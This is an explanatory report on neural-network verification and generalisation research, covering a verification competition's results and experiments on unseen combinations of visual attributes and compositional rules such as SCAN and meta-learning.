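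In the competition's main track, 13 tools worked on 3,373 problems, each with a network, a range of inputs, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of them, proving that the requirement held in 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 92 percent. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. The table shows some of the winner's results.

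| Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Proofs | Violations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
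| VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 138-million-parameter image classifier had a time limit of about 20 minutes per problem, and some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were much smaller but contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. Even the largest network in the competition is small compared with language models, which have billions of parameters.

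The success rates also depend on how the organisers and participants chose the problems. For the transformers, they left out images that a simple method could verify and images that an attack had caused the network to mislabel. A random selection would include both, so 123 out of 200 does not estimate how robust these networks are.

The traffic-sign results show that accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to the worst case. The three networks correctly labeled 82 to 96 percent of German test images. The 45 problems allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels, and in 36 of them the winning tool found a permitted image that the network mislabeled. No tool proved any of the remaining nine free of such images.

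Verification tools can themselves have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The winner had one such case, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. This perfect score needs confirmation, because the transformer problems contain hardly any known violations that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. To catch such errors, the organisers include some problems with known answers or deliberately hidden violations. In the longer term, they want the tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

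Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation. If an output is extremely close to a limit, rounding can make the network violate a requirement that it meets in exact arithmetic, or the reverse. For a safety argument, engineers would therefore want to prove that the output stays within the limit by some margin.

### Classes without a mathematical definition

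ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its five inputs are physical quantities, so a description like "the other aircraft is far away and much slower" translates into ranges for distance and speed. Some control systems are simple enough to verify in full. One set of problems in the competition covers controllers with two to six inputs and requires a safety property to hold everywhere in a bounded set of states. The best tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding a violation in the other six.

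A camera image reaches the network as pixel values, and no single value records whether a pedestrian is present. To prove something about every image of a pedestrian, an engineer would need a formula that is true for every array of pixels showing a pedestrian and false for every other array. It would have to be true for pedestrians who are carrying umbrellas, pushing prams or half hidden behind a van. As with deer in fog, nobody knows how to write such a formula. If somebody did, it would be a perfect pedestrian detector and could replace the network.

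Engineers therefore prove properties of smaller or artificial classes. A common choice, used in most of the image problems above, is the set of images almost identical to a given photograph. A proof for one photograph of a pedestrian covers an enormous number of images, but not an image of the same pedestrian one step further to the left. Covering all images of pedestrians this way would require a photograph close to every possible one.

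A physical change, such as a movement of the camera, can also define a class of inputs. In a competition task about indoor robots, the tools had to show that a network still recognised an object when the camera moved slightly. The movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre in each direction, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The best tools solved 99 of 100 such problems, 93 of them with proofs. At that scale, covering one metre of movement along a straight line in a single scene would take 50,000 proofs.

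For text, the competition uses sentences about medical questions and about whether a chatbot is a robot. Its designers reworded each sentence without changing the meaning, converted each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. A proof then covers every point in the box, but some points may not correspond to any sentence, and a new phrasing may fall outside. The network misclassified at least one point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but this alone doesn't show how often it would misclassify a real sentence.

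Generative models allow much broader classes of inputs. In another task, a network generates camera images of a road with a vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the input distance. Of 21 such problems, the best tool proved that the estimate stays close in eight and found violations in 12.

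Each proof covers every image the generator can produce from a given range of the five numbers, which is closer to what an engineer cares about than random-looking changes to pixels. But, as with artificial fog, the proof applies to real roads only as far as the generated images match them. For example, if the generator never produces a lorry with its tailgate down, the proof doesn't cover such lorries.

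The generator is also a trained network. To prove that the obstacle classifier recognises a deer on cobbles on a foggy, unlit night, engineers would need a generator that produces realistic images of such scenes. If the generator's training photographs lack the same combination, the engineers have to trust it on the kind of input for which they wanted a proof.

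## Experiments on unseen combinations of visual attributes

Engineers can't measure how a network handles photographs of deer on foggy, unlit cobbles if they have none. Researchers can study how networks handle unseen combinations by starting with images of every combination of a few attributes, withholding some combinations from training, and testing the network on those.

*Complexity Induction* (2026) gives a simple example. Each image shows a circle, a rectangle or a triangle in red, blue, green or yellow, which makes 12 combinations. In one version of the experiment, red circles and yellow triangles appear only in the test. The training images still include red rectangles, red triangles, and circles in the other three colours.

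If the network mislabels a red circle, the cause can't be an unfamiliar colour or shape. It also can't be a new camera or different lighting, because the same program drew all the images. Photographs from a new town would differ from the training data in several of these ways at once.

Results would be hard to interpret if a test mixed unseen combinations of familiar values with values outside the training range. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to draw an object of a requested size at a requested position. After training on 75 percent of the combinations, the generators drew the right size in 99.7 percent of images when tested on the withheld combinations. They did so in 22 percent of images when the size was outside the training range, and in 9 percent when only the position was outside the range,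 although the requested sizes were familiar. An unfamiliar value of one attribute can therefore impair how a network handles familiar values of another.

According to *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026), researchers have no agreed definition of generalisation to unseen combinations. The paper distinguishes recombining an object's attributes from recombining the relations between objects. Most of the experiments below concern attributes, so they don't show whether a network trained on images of dogs and of people on bicycles would recognise a dog on a bicycle.

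### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 5,000 training runs on six data sets. Five contain computer-drawn images, and the sixth, MPI3D, contains photographs of objects on a robot arm. The networks had to label every relevant factor, such as shape, size and colour, and an answer counted as correct only if all the labels were right.

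Each test has an index, c, found by counting the factor values that each test image shares with the most similar training image and taking the lowest count in the test set. For example, a test image for the obstacle classifier might show a deer in fog, on cobbles, on an unlit night. If the training data include a deer in fog on cobbles at dusk, the count is 3. If no training image shares more than one of the four values, the count is 1. At an index of 0, every test image contains at least one value that never appeared in training.

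Training used about 60 percent of the images at every index, so differences in accuracy don't come from the amount of data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes that vary in four factors: shape, size, horizontal position and vertical position.

| Network | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, a small convolutional network | 0 | 21.4 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
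| DenseNet-121, another convolutional network | 0 | 56.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Swin-Tiny, a transformer for images | 0 | 19.0 | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-101, trained on other photographs first | 0 | 8.6 | 89.0 | 63.1 |
| A separate ResNet-18 for each factor | 0 | 61.3 | 99.6 | 97.2 |

All five networks got at least 99.9 percent of new images of familiar combinations right, so an ordinary held-out test would not have distinguished the network that scored 8.6 percent on unseen combinations from the one that scored 61.3 percent. Nearly all the networks in the study were close to perfect on familiar combinations, although accuracy was lower on Cars3D, where they had to tell 183 types of car apart.

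No network generalised on any data set when the attribute values themselves were new. This was almost inevitable given the experimental design, because a classifier that has never seen "large" as a correct answer has only learned not to give it. The obstacle classifier has the same problem if "kangaroo" was never a correct answer in its training data.

Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the index. The biggest jump in the table is from an index of 1 to 2. At an index of 2, the training images contain every pair of values, much like the covering arrays used in combinatorial testing. But they contain about 60 percent of all combinations, so the result doesn't show that training on 60 of the obstacle classifier's 1,200 combinations would be enough. Training on every pair helped much less on I-RAVEN, a set of panels from visual puzzles, where ResNet-18's accuracy rose only from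 11 to 18 percent.

Some pairs of factors are much harder than others. In separate runs, Camposampiero and colleagues withheld 10 percent of the combinations of just two factors. ResNet-18 averaged 90 percent accuracy on the withheld combinations in Shapes3D, which shows coloured solids in a room. In dSprites, it got every withheld image wrong when the two factors were shape and size. Almost every type of network struggled with this pair in every data set that had both factors, and the researchers suspect that the two interact. For example, a circle covers about a fifth less area than a square of the same width, so a network can't judge width from area without knowing the shape.

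Training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't help. Training the networks first on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, generally made the results worse.

### Separate layers for each attribute

An ordinary network computes one set of features from an image and uses it to predict all the labels. Training it to recognise shape also changes the features it uses for size. It can end up with a feature for "small square" instead of separate features for "small" and "square". This works well for combinations in the training data, but not for a new one such as a small circle.

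The most thorough remedy is to train a separate network for each factor, as in the last row of the table. This raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points over the best type of ordinary network. However, it took four to seven times as many parameters as a single network, and each additional factor adds more.

Camposampiero and colleagues propose a more compact design, the Attribute Invariant Network. Each attribute gets its own first layer and its own final classifier, and all attributes share the layers in between, so during training a mistake about colour never changes the first layer for shape. This increases the number of parameters by only 6 to 16 percent. The next table gives the accuracy at an index of 1 for four of the data sets.

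| Data set | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-RAVEN, puzzle panels | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR, solids in several materials | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Cars3D, computer models of cars | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| MPI3D, photographs | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |

The reported gain of 23.43 percent is the average number of percentage points by which accuracy exceeded that of ResNet-18. In these four data sets, the gain ranges from 10 to 55 points. The improved networks still misclassified between a third and a little over half of the images, which would be far too many for a safety function.

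The design also requires people to identify the factors and label them in the training images. For the obstacle classifier, they would have to label the weather, light and road surface in every photograph, although the car only needs the obstacle type. In a test with some wrong labels and two unlabelled factors, the new design still scored higher than the best ordinary network (46.8 versus 38.1 percent). Even with perfect labels, separate first layers don't guarantee that the network keeps the attributes separate, because the shared layers can still let colour affect the prediction of shape.

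### More images or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) compared ways of changing the training data, which is often easier than changing the network. In their experiments, two attributes take n values each, giving n × n possible combinations. The training set includes k combinations for each value, or n × k in total.

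With n = 3 and k = 2, a network trains on six of the nine combinations. Networks trained from scratch were nearly perfect on those six. On the other three, their accuracy at reading coloured handwritten digits fell by about 78 percentage points. In every data set, though, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17 points.

A likely explanation is that the network uses the easier attribute as a clue to the harder one. Suppose the red digits in training are always 0 or 1. Red then rules out 2, and colour is easier to recognise than a digit's shape. A network that relies on this clue will label a red 2 as 0 or 1.

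There were still drops of 60 to 80 points with four times as many images of the same combinations. However, this experiment had k = 1, so each colour always appeared with the same digit. The colour and digit labels therefore carried exactly the same information, and the network could not learn to distinguish the two attributes from any number of these images.

Sethi and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because their training data included several combinations for most values. They trained generators on four shapes and eight colours, using 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. Accuracy on withheld combinations rose when they spread the same number of images over more combinations, but adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve it.

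Uselis and colleagues also found that accuracy improved when they added more values for each attribute or more combinations to the training data. When training covered less than about 10 percent of the combinations, the networks did no better than guessing on the rest. When it covered 25 to 75 percent, they got roughly 60 to 80 percent of the unseen combinations right, and when it covered more than 75 percent, they got over 90 percent right on most data sets.

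The obstacle classifier's coverage of one third would fall in the middle range. The 30 percent error rate assumed earlier for its missing combinations is therefore plausible, although drawings with two attributes are weak evidence about road scenes with four. If its engineers can take another 10,000 photographs, they should probably photograph missing combinations rather than more deer in daylight.

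High coverage doesn't always help. When Sethi and colleagues asked image generators for a certain number of objects of a certain shape, the generators got the shape right in only 10 percent of images of withheld combinations, even at 75 percent coverage. They mostly drew objects that touched and merged into one.

The figures from Uselis and colleagues are also on the high side because of how they chose the final networks. Training produces a series of versions, or checkpoints, and they deliberately kept the one that did best on the withheld combinations, to give the networks the best possible chance. An engineer who has no images of the missing combinations has to choose a checkpoint by its performance on familiar ones. In the experiments of Camposampiero and colleagues, choosing this way gave an accuracy about 9 points lower, on average, than the best checkpoint.

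### Additive representations

Uselis and colleagues also examined what changes inside a network when it starts to handle new combinations. Before the final classifier, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. The representation is additive if it is the sum of one part for each attribute, such as a part for the colour and a part for the shape. In that case,

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

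because the two "red" parts and the two "square" parts cancel. Suppose the representation has two numbers, with red = (3, 0), blue = (1, 0), square = (0, 5) and circle = (0, 2). The training images then have the following representations:

- red square: (3, 5)
- red circle: (3, 2)
- blue square: (1, 5)

The formula puts a blue circle at (1, 5) + (3, 2) − (3, 5) = (1, 2). A classifier trained on the other three combinations could learn to output "circle" whenever the second number is below 3.5, and it would then classify the blue circle correctly too. But a network need not be additive. It could represent a blue circle as (1, 4) and still label all the training images correctly, in which case the same classifier would label the blue circle a square.

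Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representation is additive, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to learn to label all n × n combinations correctly. A linear classifier makes its decision from weighted sums like the one above. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it can learn from 200 of the 10,000 combinations.

The theorem requires the representation to be exactly additive for every combination, including the unseen ones. The parts for different values must also be independent enough. For instance, the part for "medium" can't lie exactly halfway between those for "small" and "large". Uselis and colleagues expect that this second condition can be relaxed.

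The choice of training combinations matters too. Suppose red and blue appear only with squares and circles, while green and yellow appear only with stars and hearts. Each value appears in two combinations, but a classifier can still use "square or circle" as evidence for "red or blue" and label a green square red. The training combinations have to form a chain that links all the values, such as one that starts with red square, red circle, blue circle and blue star.

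In practice, two combinations per value are rarely enough for a network trained from scratch, because training also has to produce the additive representation. Uselis and colleagues found a strongly additive structure only when training covered more than about 75 percent of the combinations. Sethi and colleagues found that accuracy on withheld combinations of colour and shape was about 40 percent when each shape appeared with two colours on average, between 59 and 100 percent with four, and 100 percent with six or more.

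### Large pretrained networks

The theorem would be more useful for a network that already had an additive representation from earlier training. Uselis and colleagues therefore tested several large networks, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINO, which learned from images without labels. They estimated the part of the representation for each attribute value from two combinations, then used these parts to label the remaining combinations.

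In every data set, the best network was right more than 90 percent of the time on at least one attribute, but none was perfect. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 did best on shapes. When Uselis and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on the networks' representations, all the pretrained networks beat a network trained from scratch, but their accuracy still depended on how many combinations the classifier had seen.

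This seems to conflict with Camposampiero and colleagues' finding that earlier training made networks worse. Camposampiero and colleagues retrained the whole network on the new images, which can overwrite useful features, while Uselis and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only the classifier. This may explain the different results.

Even enormous data sets leave out many combinations. In LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web, most of the adjective-noun pairs that Uselis and colleagues checked never occur. "Melted apple" is one of their examples of a rare or absent pair.

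In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) later proved that, under certain conditions, a network needs an additive representation to generalize to unseen combinations. The proof assumes two values per attribute and a fixed network with a linear classifier on top. It also assumes that the classifier gives the same predictions whichever permitted set of combinations it learned from. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, partly because training usually changes the whole network.

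They also measured how additive the representations are in CLIP, DINO and SigLIP, a similar network. The score is the share of the variation between representations that a sum of parts explains, so perfectly additive representations would score 1. The networks scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Networks with higher scores were more accurate on unseen combinations.

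### Networks that bind attributes explicitly

Some researchers design the network to keep attributes separate instead of relying on training to separate them. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) represents an object as, in effect, a small table with a row for each attribute, such as one containing a code for the colour and another containing a code for the shape. The network can look up or replace the colour without changing the shape.

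They tested this on a task in which the network has to copy an attribute from one object to another, for example by giving a square the colour of a red circle. Red squares never appeared in training. A single layer of the new design had a lower error on red squares than a single layer of either of two standard designs. It still had a lower error when they added a code that mixed shape and colour, which earlier methods had struggled with.

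However, the experimenters supplied the attribute codes by hand, so the network never had to find the colour and shape in an image, the step at which the networks in the earlier experiments failed. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz also point out that the advantage may not persist in networks with many layers.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes an older design, ESBN, that stores images in a memory alongside abstract variables. ESBN applied rules such as "same or different" almost perfectly to objects it had never seen, but only in narrow tasks where all the objects belonged to one small problem. The paper also cites evidence that the most advanced systems for images and text still mix up which attribute belongs to which object.

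### Leaving a combination out of training

Engineers can reasonably leave deer in fog out of the training data if deer and fog each appear in enough other combinations and the network represents them additively. The representation of a deer in fog doesn't have to be an exact sum, as long as it still falls on the "deer" side of the classifier's boundaries.

This condition fails if the combination creates something that neither part shows separately. For example, headlights at night light up fog and produce a white glare. Photographs of foggy days and clear nights don't contain that glare, so we shouldn't expect adding a part for "fog" to a part for "night" to reproduce it.

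*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem for image generators that allows such interactions. In the paper's example, a generator that had learned from chickens how a beak picks up rice could draw a peacock eating rice without having seen one do so. The training data must show each of the smaller interactions that the new scene requires, but they can appear in different images. By the same reasoning, the network could learn about the glare from photographs of cardboard boxes in fog at night, and the engineers wouldn't need photographs of deer in those conditions. The theorem assumes that the network has learned the true hidden structure of the images, which is at least as hard to verify as additivity.

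Additivity is difficult to check in a deployed network. To test whether the representation of a deer in fog equals the sum of its parts, engineers need pictures of deer in fog, which they don't have. A high score on the combinations they do have is encouraging, but it is an average and doesn't give the failure rate for the missing one. They can also check only the factors that someone has listed, which may not include wet roads.

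They could instead withhold some combinations they do have, train the network on the rest and test it on the withheld ones. The choice of withheld combinations can make this test far too easy. In some of their runs, Camposampiero and colleagues withheld one extra combination as a check during training. With ResNet-18 on dSprites at an index of 1, the network was right on every image of the extra combination but on only 21 percent of the test images. The training data probably contained combinations much more similar to the extra one than to those in the test.

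Withheld combinations should therefore be as far from the remaining training data as the missing ones are. For the obstacle classifier, the engineers can count how many values each of the 800 missing combinations shares with its nearest training example, and withhold combinations with equally low counts. The result could still be too optimistic, because combinations are often missing for a reason that also makes them hard to classify, such as poor visibility.

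If the engineers can get a few hundred representative photographs of deer in fog, they can test the network on them and apply the 3/n rule, whether or not the network's representation is additive.

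## Experiments on unseen combinations of rules and reasoning steps

The order of words, rules and reasoning steps can matter because one can act on the result of another, whereas properties such as "red" and "circle" can be combined in any order. For example, "7 − 4" and "4 − 7" have the same parts but different answers. A network can therefore recognise every part of an input and still apply the parts in the wrong order, or stop after the first step.

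### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Research on unseen combinations grew out of a dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s, many psychologists began to model thinking with neural networks, an approach called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that these models didn't explain a basic fact about language. Anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. A tourist who memorises sentences from a phrase book lacks it, because they can learn one of these sentences without learning the other.

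They concluded that people build both sentences, and the matching thoughts, from the same parts by the same rules. They described neural networks as learning associations between inputs and outputs. Learning this way does not ensure that a network that handles the first sentence also handles the second.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn denied only that association guarantees systematic behaviour, not that a network could behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accepted that a rule-following machine can be built out of a network, but in that case the machine's rules provide the guarantee. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) therefore describes the challenge as explaining systematicity without merely building such a machine.

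The same distinction separates the ticket machine's program, whose rules engineers can read, from a network that has only passed its tests.

### The SCAN commands

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) used the challenge to test the recurrent networks that then dominated machine translation. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, updating an internal summary with each word. A second network then turns the summary into an output, one symbol at a time.

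Lake and Baroni's data set, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For "jump twice", the network should output JUMP JUMP. For "jump around right", it should output a right turn followed by a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and withheld different commands from training in each experiment.

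| Commands withheld from training | Best accuracy on them |
| --- | --- |
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All commands that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All commands that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the first result, accuracy was still about 93 percent after training on only 4 percent of the commands. This does not show that the networks had learned the rules, because they only had to join familiar phrases. Most commands consist of two phrases joined by "and" or "after", and even a training set with 2 percent of the commands contained every phrase in the test, eight times on average.

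Longer outputs were much harder, even though the training data included examples of every word and rule. The best network often stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced it to continue to the right length, its accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent, so stopping early explains only part of the failure.

In the last two experiments, the networks saw the command "turn left" or "jump" many times, but only by itself. The accuracy probably differed because the action of turning left also occurs in the correct outputs for other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks could learn how it fits into a longer sequence. The action of jumping occurred only as the output for "jump" by itself.

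Even the success with "turn left" had odd exceptions. One network gave the right output for "jump right and turn left twice" but not for "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the longer command but not the shorter one.

Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" test may be unfair, because the network has little evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking, so they added a few longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3 percent with 8 added commands, 77.8 percent with 16, and 88.4 percent with 32. A few dozen commands thus fixed most of the errors on thousands of others, which is useful to engineers who can add examples. But a network that had learned the rule would not have needed the added commands, and it would not have failed on the remaining 12 percent.

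In a small translation experiment with a similar result, repeating one sentence didn't make up for a lack of variety. Lake and Baroni added an invented adjective to English-French training data by repeating the sentence "I am daxy" 1,000 times. They then tested the network on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when the adjective was "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

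*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of words that the network had already seen in combination, and found that the network generalised considerably but still fell short of following systematic rules. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones, but their errors showed no pattern suggesting they had mastered any of the rules.

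### Training on many small languages

In 2023, the same two researchers reported a way to get much more systematic behaviour from an ordinary transformer. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training and left the network's design alone. Meta-learning means training a network on many small learning tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Their version, meta-learning for compositionality, works as follows:

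1. A program invents a small language with its own words and rules.
2. The network receives a set of study examples from this language, together with a new instruction.
3. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring its output for the instruction closer to the correct one.
4. The program invents another language, in which the same words have different meanings, and the process starts again.

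Suppose the study examples show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a blue circle and "dax fep" means three red circles. The correct output for "wif fep" is three blue circles. In the next language, "fep" might reverse the order of the words around it, so memorising its meaning does not help. The network can only do well by inferring the meanings from the study examples. Its parameters no longer change at test time, and its only information about a new language comes from the examples in its input.

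Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task, with 14 study examples and 10 new instructions. They produced the correct output 80.7 percent of the time. The network from the best of ten training runs was right 82.4 percent of the time when the researchers sampled outputs according to the network's probabilities, and 100 percent when they took its most probable output.

The scores of 80.7 and 82.4 percent are similar partly because the researchers deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training outputs at about the rate people made them. The score of 100 percent is better evidence of systematic behaviour. The human results also weaken part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, since people were less consistent than a rule-following machine.

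The method also reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test to less than 1 percent. The researchers shuffled the meanings of words of the same type between episodes, so that "jump" could mean walking in one and looking in another. This gave the network the missing evidence that "jump" behaves like other verbs, but someone had to know which words were of the same type.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports similar results for combinations of colours and animals. After meta-learning, a network did well on combinations that were missing from the study examples.

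Lake and Baroni expect their method to succeed only when a new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. A new language can therefore differ from the training languages, but it has to be of the same kind.

### Longer inputs and new rules

How narrow that condition is depends on what counts as familiar. Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of the transformer with the 2023 method, then varied the tasks one property at a time. They also tested the three networks Lake and Baroni had released and found similar limits.

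On the standard benchmark of 200 languages, the copy scored 95.2 percent. Each language has a set of rule forms, which are the patterns of its rules without their particular words, such as "repeat the preceding word three times". In 178 of the languages, all the rule forms had already occurred together in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained a new form. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether the network can use new words in familiar rule forms. That is useful generalisation, but much less than the ability to learn any rule from examples.

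Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the instruction. It fell from 98.4 percent for two words to 64.5 percent for eight, although training had included instructions of up to eight words. It was 16.3 percent for nine words and below 1 percent for ten or more. Lake and Baroni's condition covers the sharp drop at nine words but not the decline before it. Most of the training instructions were short, so the network had probably been trained on too few long ones.

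The limit on output length was even sharper. Training outputs never had more than eight symbols. When Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight correct symbols of a longer output, the network ended the output there with a probability of at least 98 percent.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give a theoretical reason to include long examples in training. They prove that, for idealised transformers with limited numerical precision, each task has a length C such that a transformer that is correct on every input up to length C is also correct on all longer inputs. If all the training inputs are shorter than C, this result does not guarantee that the transformer will be correct on longer ones.

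Random training inputs need to be longer than the threshold, because most inputs of exactly that length contain too little information. In the theorem, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the probability of getting at least C successes in K random trials, where K is the training length and each trial succeeds with probability 1/s for an alphabet of s symbols. With two symbols and a C of 10, that probability is 1/1,024 at a training length of 10 and about 59 percent at a length of 20, so the bound requires roughly 600 times fewer examples at the longer length. In practice C can be extremely large, and the proof assumes an idealised training procedure. Still, an engineer who expects long inputs should probably include some long training examples, even if this means having fewer examples in total.

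Willkomm and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar rule parts separately from unfamiliar parts. Accuracy on rules that paired two familiar halves for the first time was 95 percent, almost the same as on familiar rules. When they changed a property that all the training rules shared, such as the position of the function word, the transformer and a recurrent network got only 13 to 45 percent of new instructions right. The study examples demonstrated both kinds of new rule equally often.

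The network had also learned to treat every simple word as a single colour. In one test, the study examples together implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. The network reproduced every study example correctly, but gave only one colour when the instruction was "dax" alone.

### Chains of familiar rules

The most serious failure involved no unfamiliar rules or lengths. Willkomm and colleagues used two rules, here called f and g. Rule f swaps whatever stands on either side of it, and g keeps the order. If four words mean red, blue, green and yellow, then

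red f blue → blue red

red g blue → red blue

The instruction "red f blue g green f yellow" applies f twice and g once. In these languages, f splits the instruction first, so "blue g green" stays together. The correct output is yellow, blue, green, red. The network had seen examples of both rules and of both ways of combining two of them, and it reproduced all those examples correctly.

The network got none of these chains right. Most of its outputs were the complete reversal (yellow, green, blue, red), which would be correct if all three rules were f. It was always right on chains that did contain three f's. When Willkomm and colleagues split each failed type of chain into an inner expression and a final step, and gave the network each part separately, it got both right in 98.8 percent of cases.

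If the chain failed only when one of its steps failed, accuracy on the whole chain would have been about 99 percent instead of zero. Engineers who test each step separately therefore can't assume that the network will carry out the steps together. They have to test the whole chain, or make the system run the steps one at a time and pass each result to the next.

Willkomm and colleagues don't know how people would do on these chains, so the result doesn't show that the network is less systematic than a person. Training on more varied chains might fix this failure, but the engineer would face the same question about the next unfamiliar type of combination. Willkomm and colleagues cite an experiment on visual puzzles in which success with longer chains also depended on practice with shorter ones. Removing two-step combinations from the examples reduced accuracy on three-step combinations from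 87 to 21 percent.

### Interchangeable parts and substitution coverage

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate, before testing, which combinations the training data support. The method applies to inputs with a fixed number of symbols.

Two parts of an input are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the output. Training data can only provide evidence of this. Chang and colleagues therefore require that

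- the data contain at least k contexts in which both parts appear, where a context is everything else in the input, and
- the two parts lead to the same output in every context they share in the data.

Substitution coverage is the set of inputs reachable from the training examples by swapping such parts one or more times. It depends on the data and on k, but not on the network.

Suppose a network has to learn facts about playwrights. Each input consists of a play and a question. Getting the answer takes two steps, from the play to its playwright and from the playwright to the fact. The playwrights' names never appear in the data, and question marks show which answers are missing from the training data.

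| Play | Author's year of birth | Author's birthplace | Author's year of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Hamlet* | 1564 | Stratford | 1616 |
| *Macbeth* | 1564 | ? | 1616 |
| *Doctor Faustus* | 1564 | ? | ? |
| *Volpone* | 1572 | ? | 1637 |

*Hamlet* and *Macbeth* share two contexts, the author's years of birth and death, and have the same answer in both. With k = 2, this is enough to show that the two plays are interchangeable. Swapping *Hamlet* for *Macbeth* in the question about the author's birthplace gives the correct answer, Stratford.

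The answers for *Volpone* differ from those for every other play, so no swap leads to its author's birthplace. The input that combines "*Volpone*" and "birthplace" is therefore outside coverage, although both parts appear in the data. Counting familiar parts would not reveal this difference between *Macbeth* and *Volpone*.

*Doctor Faustus* shows why one shared context may not be enough. With k = 1, the shared year of birth makes it interchangeable with *Hamlet*, and the swap gives Stratford again. This is wrong, because Christopher Marlowe wrote *Doctor Faustus*, and he was born in Canterbury in the same year as Shakespeare. Requiring two shared contexts puts this input outside coverage. Adding Marlowe's year of death, 1593, to the data would also prevent the mistake, because the two plays would then have different answers for the author's year of death.

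Chang and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, which they trained from scratch. Each input had three symbols from a set of 50. A random table assigned an intermediate symbol to the first two, and another random table assigned the output to the intermediate symbol and the third input symbol. The network trained on 10,000 examples that showed only the inputs and outputs.

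Accuracy on new inputs rose with the number of contexts showing that the relevant parts were interchangeable, and inputs with little such evidence improved late. All the new combinations of familiar table entries were inside coverage with k = 1, so a perfect learner could in principle have got every one right, but the network needed to see the same evidence several times.

Accuracy on inputs outside coverage stayed at about 1 in 50, the same as guessing, however long training lasted. This follows from the design, because the tables were random and nothing in the data indicated the missing entries. The result confirms that the test offered no other clues, but it doesn't show that networks can never go beyond coverage.

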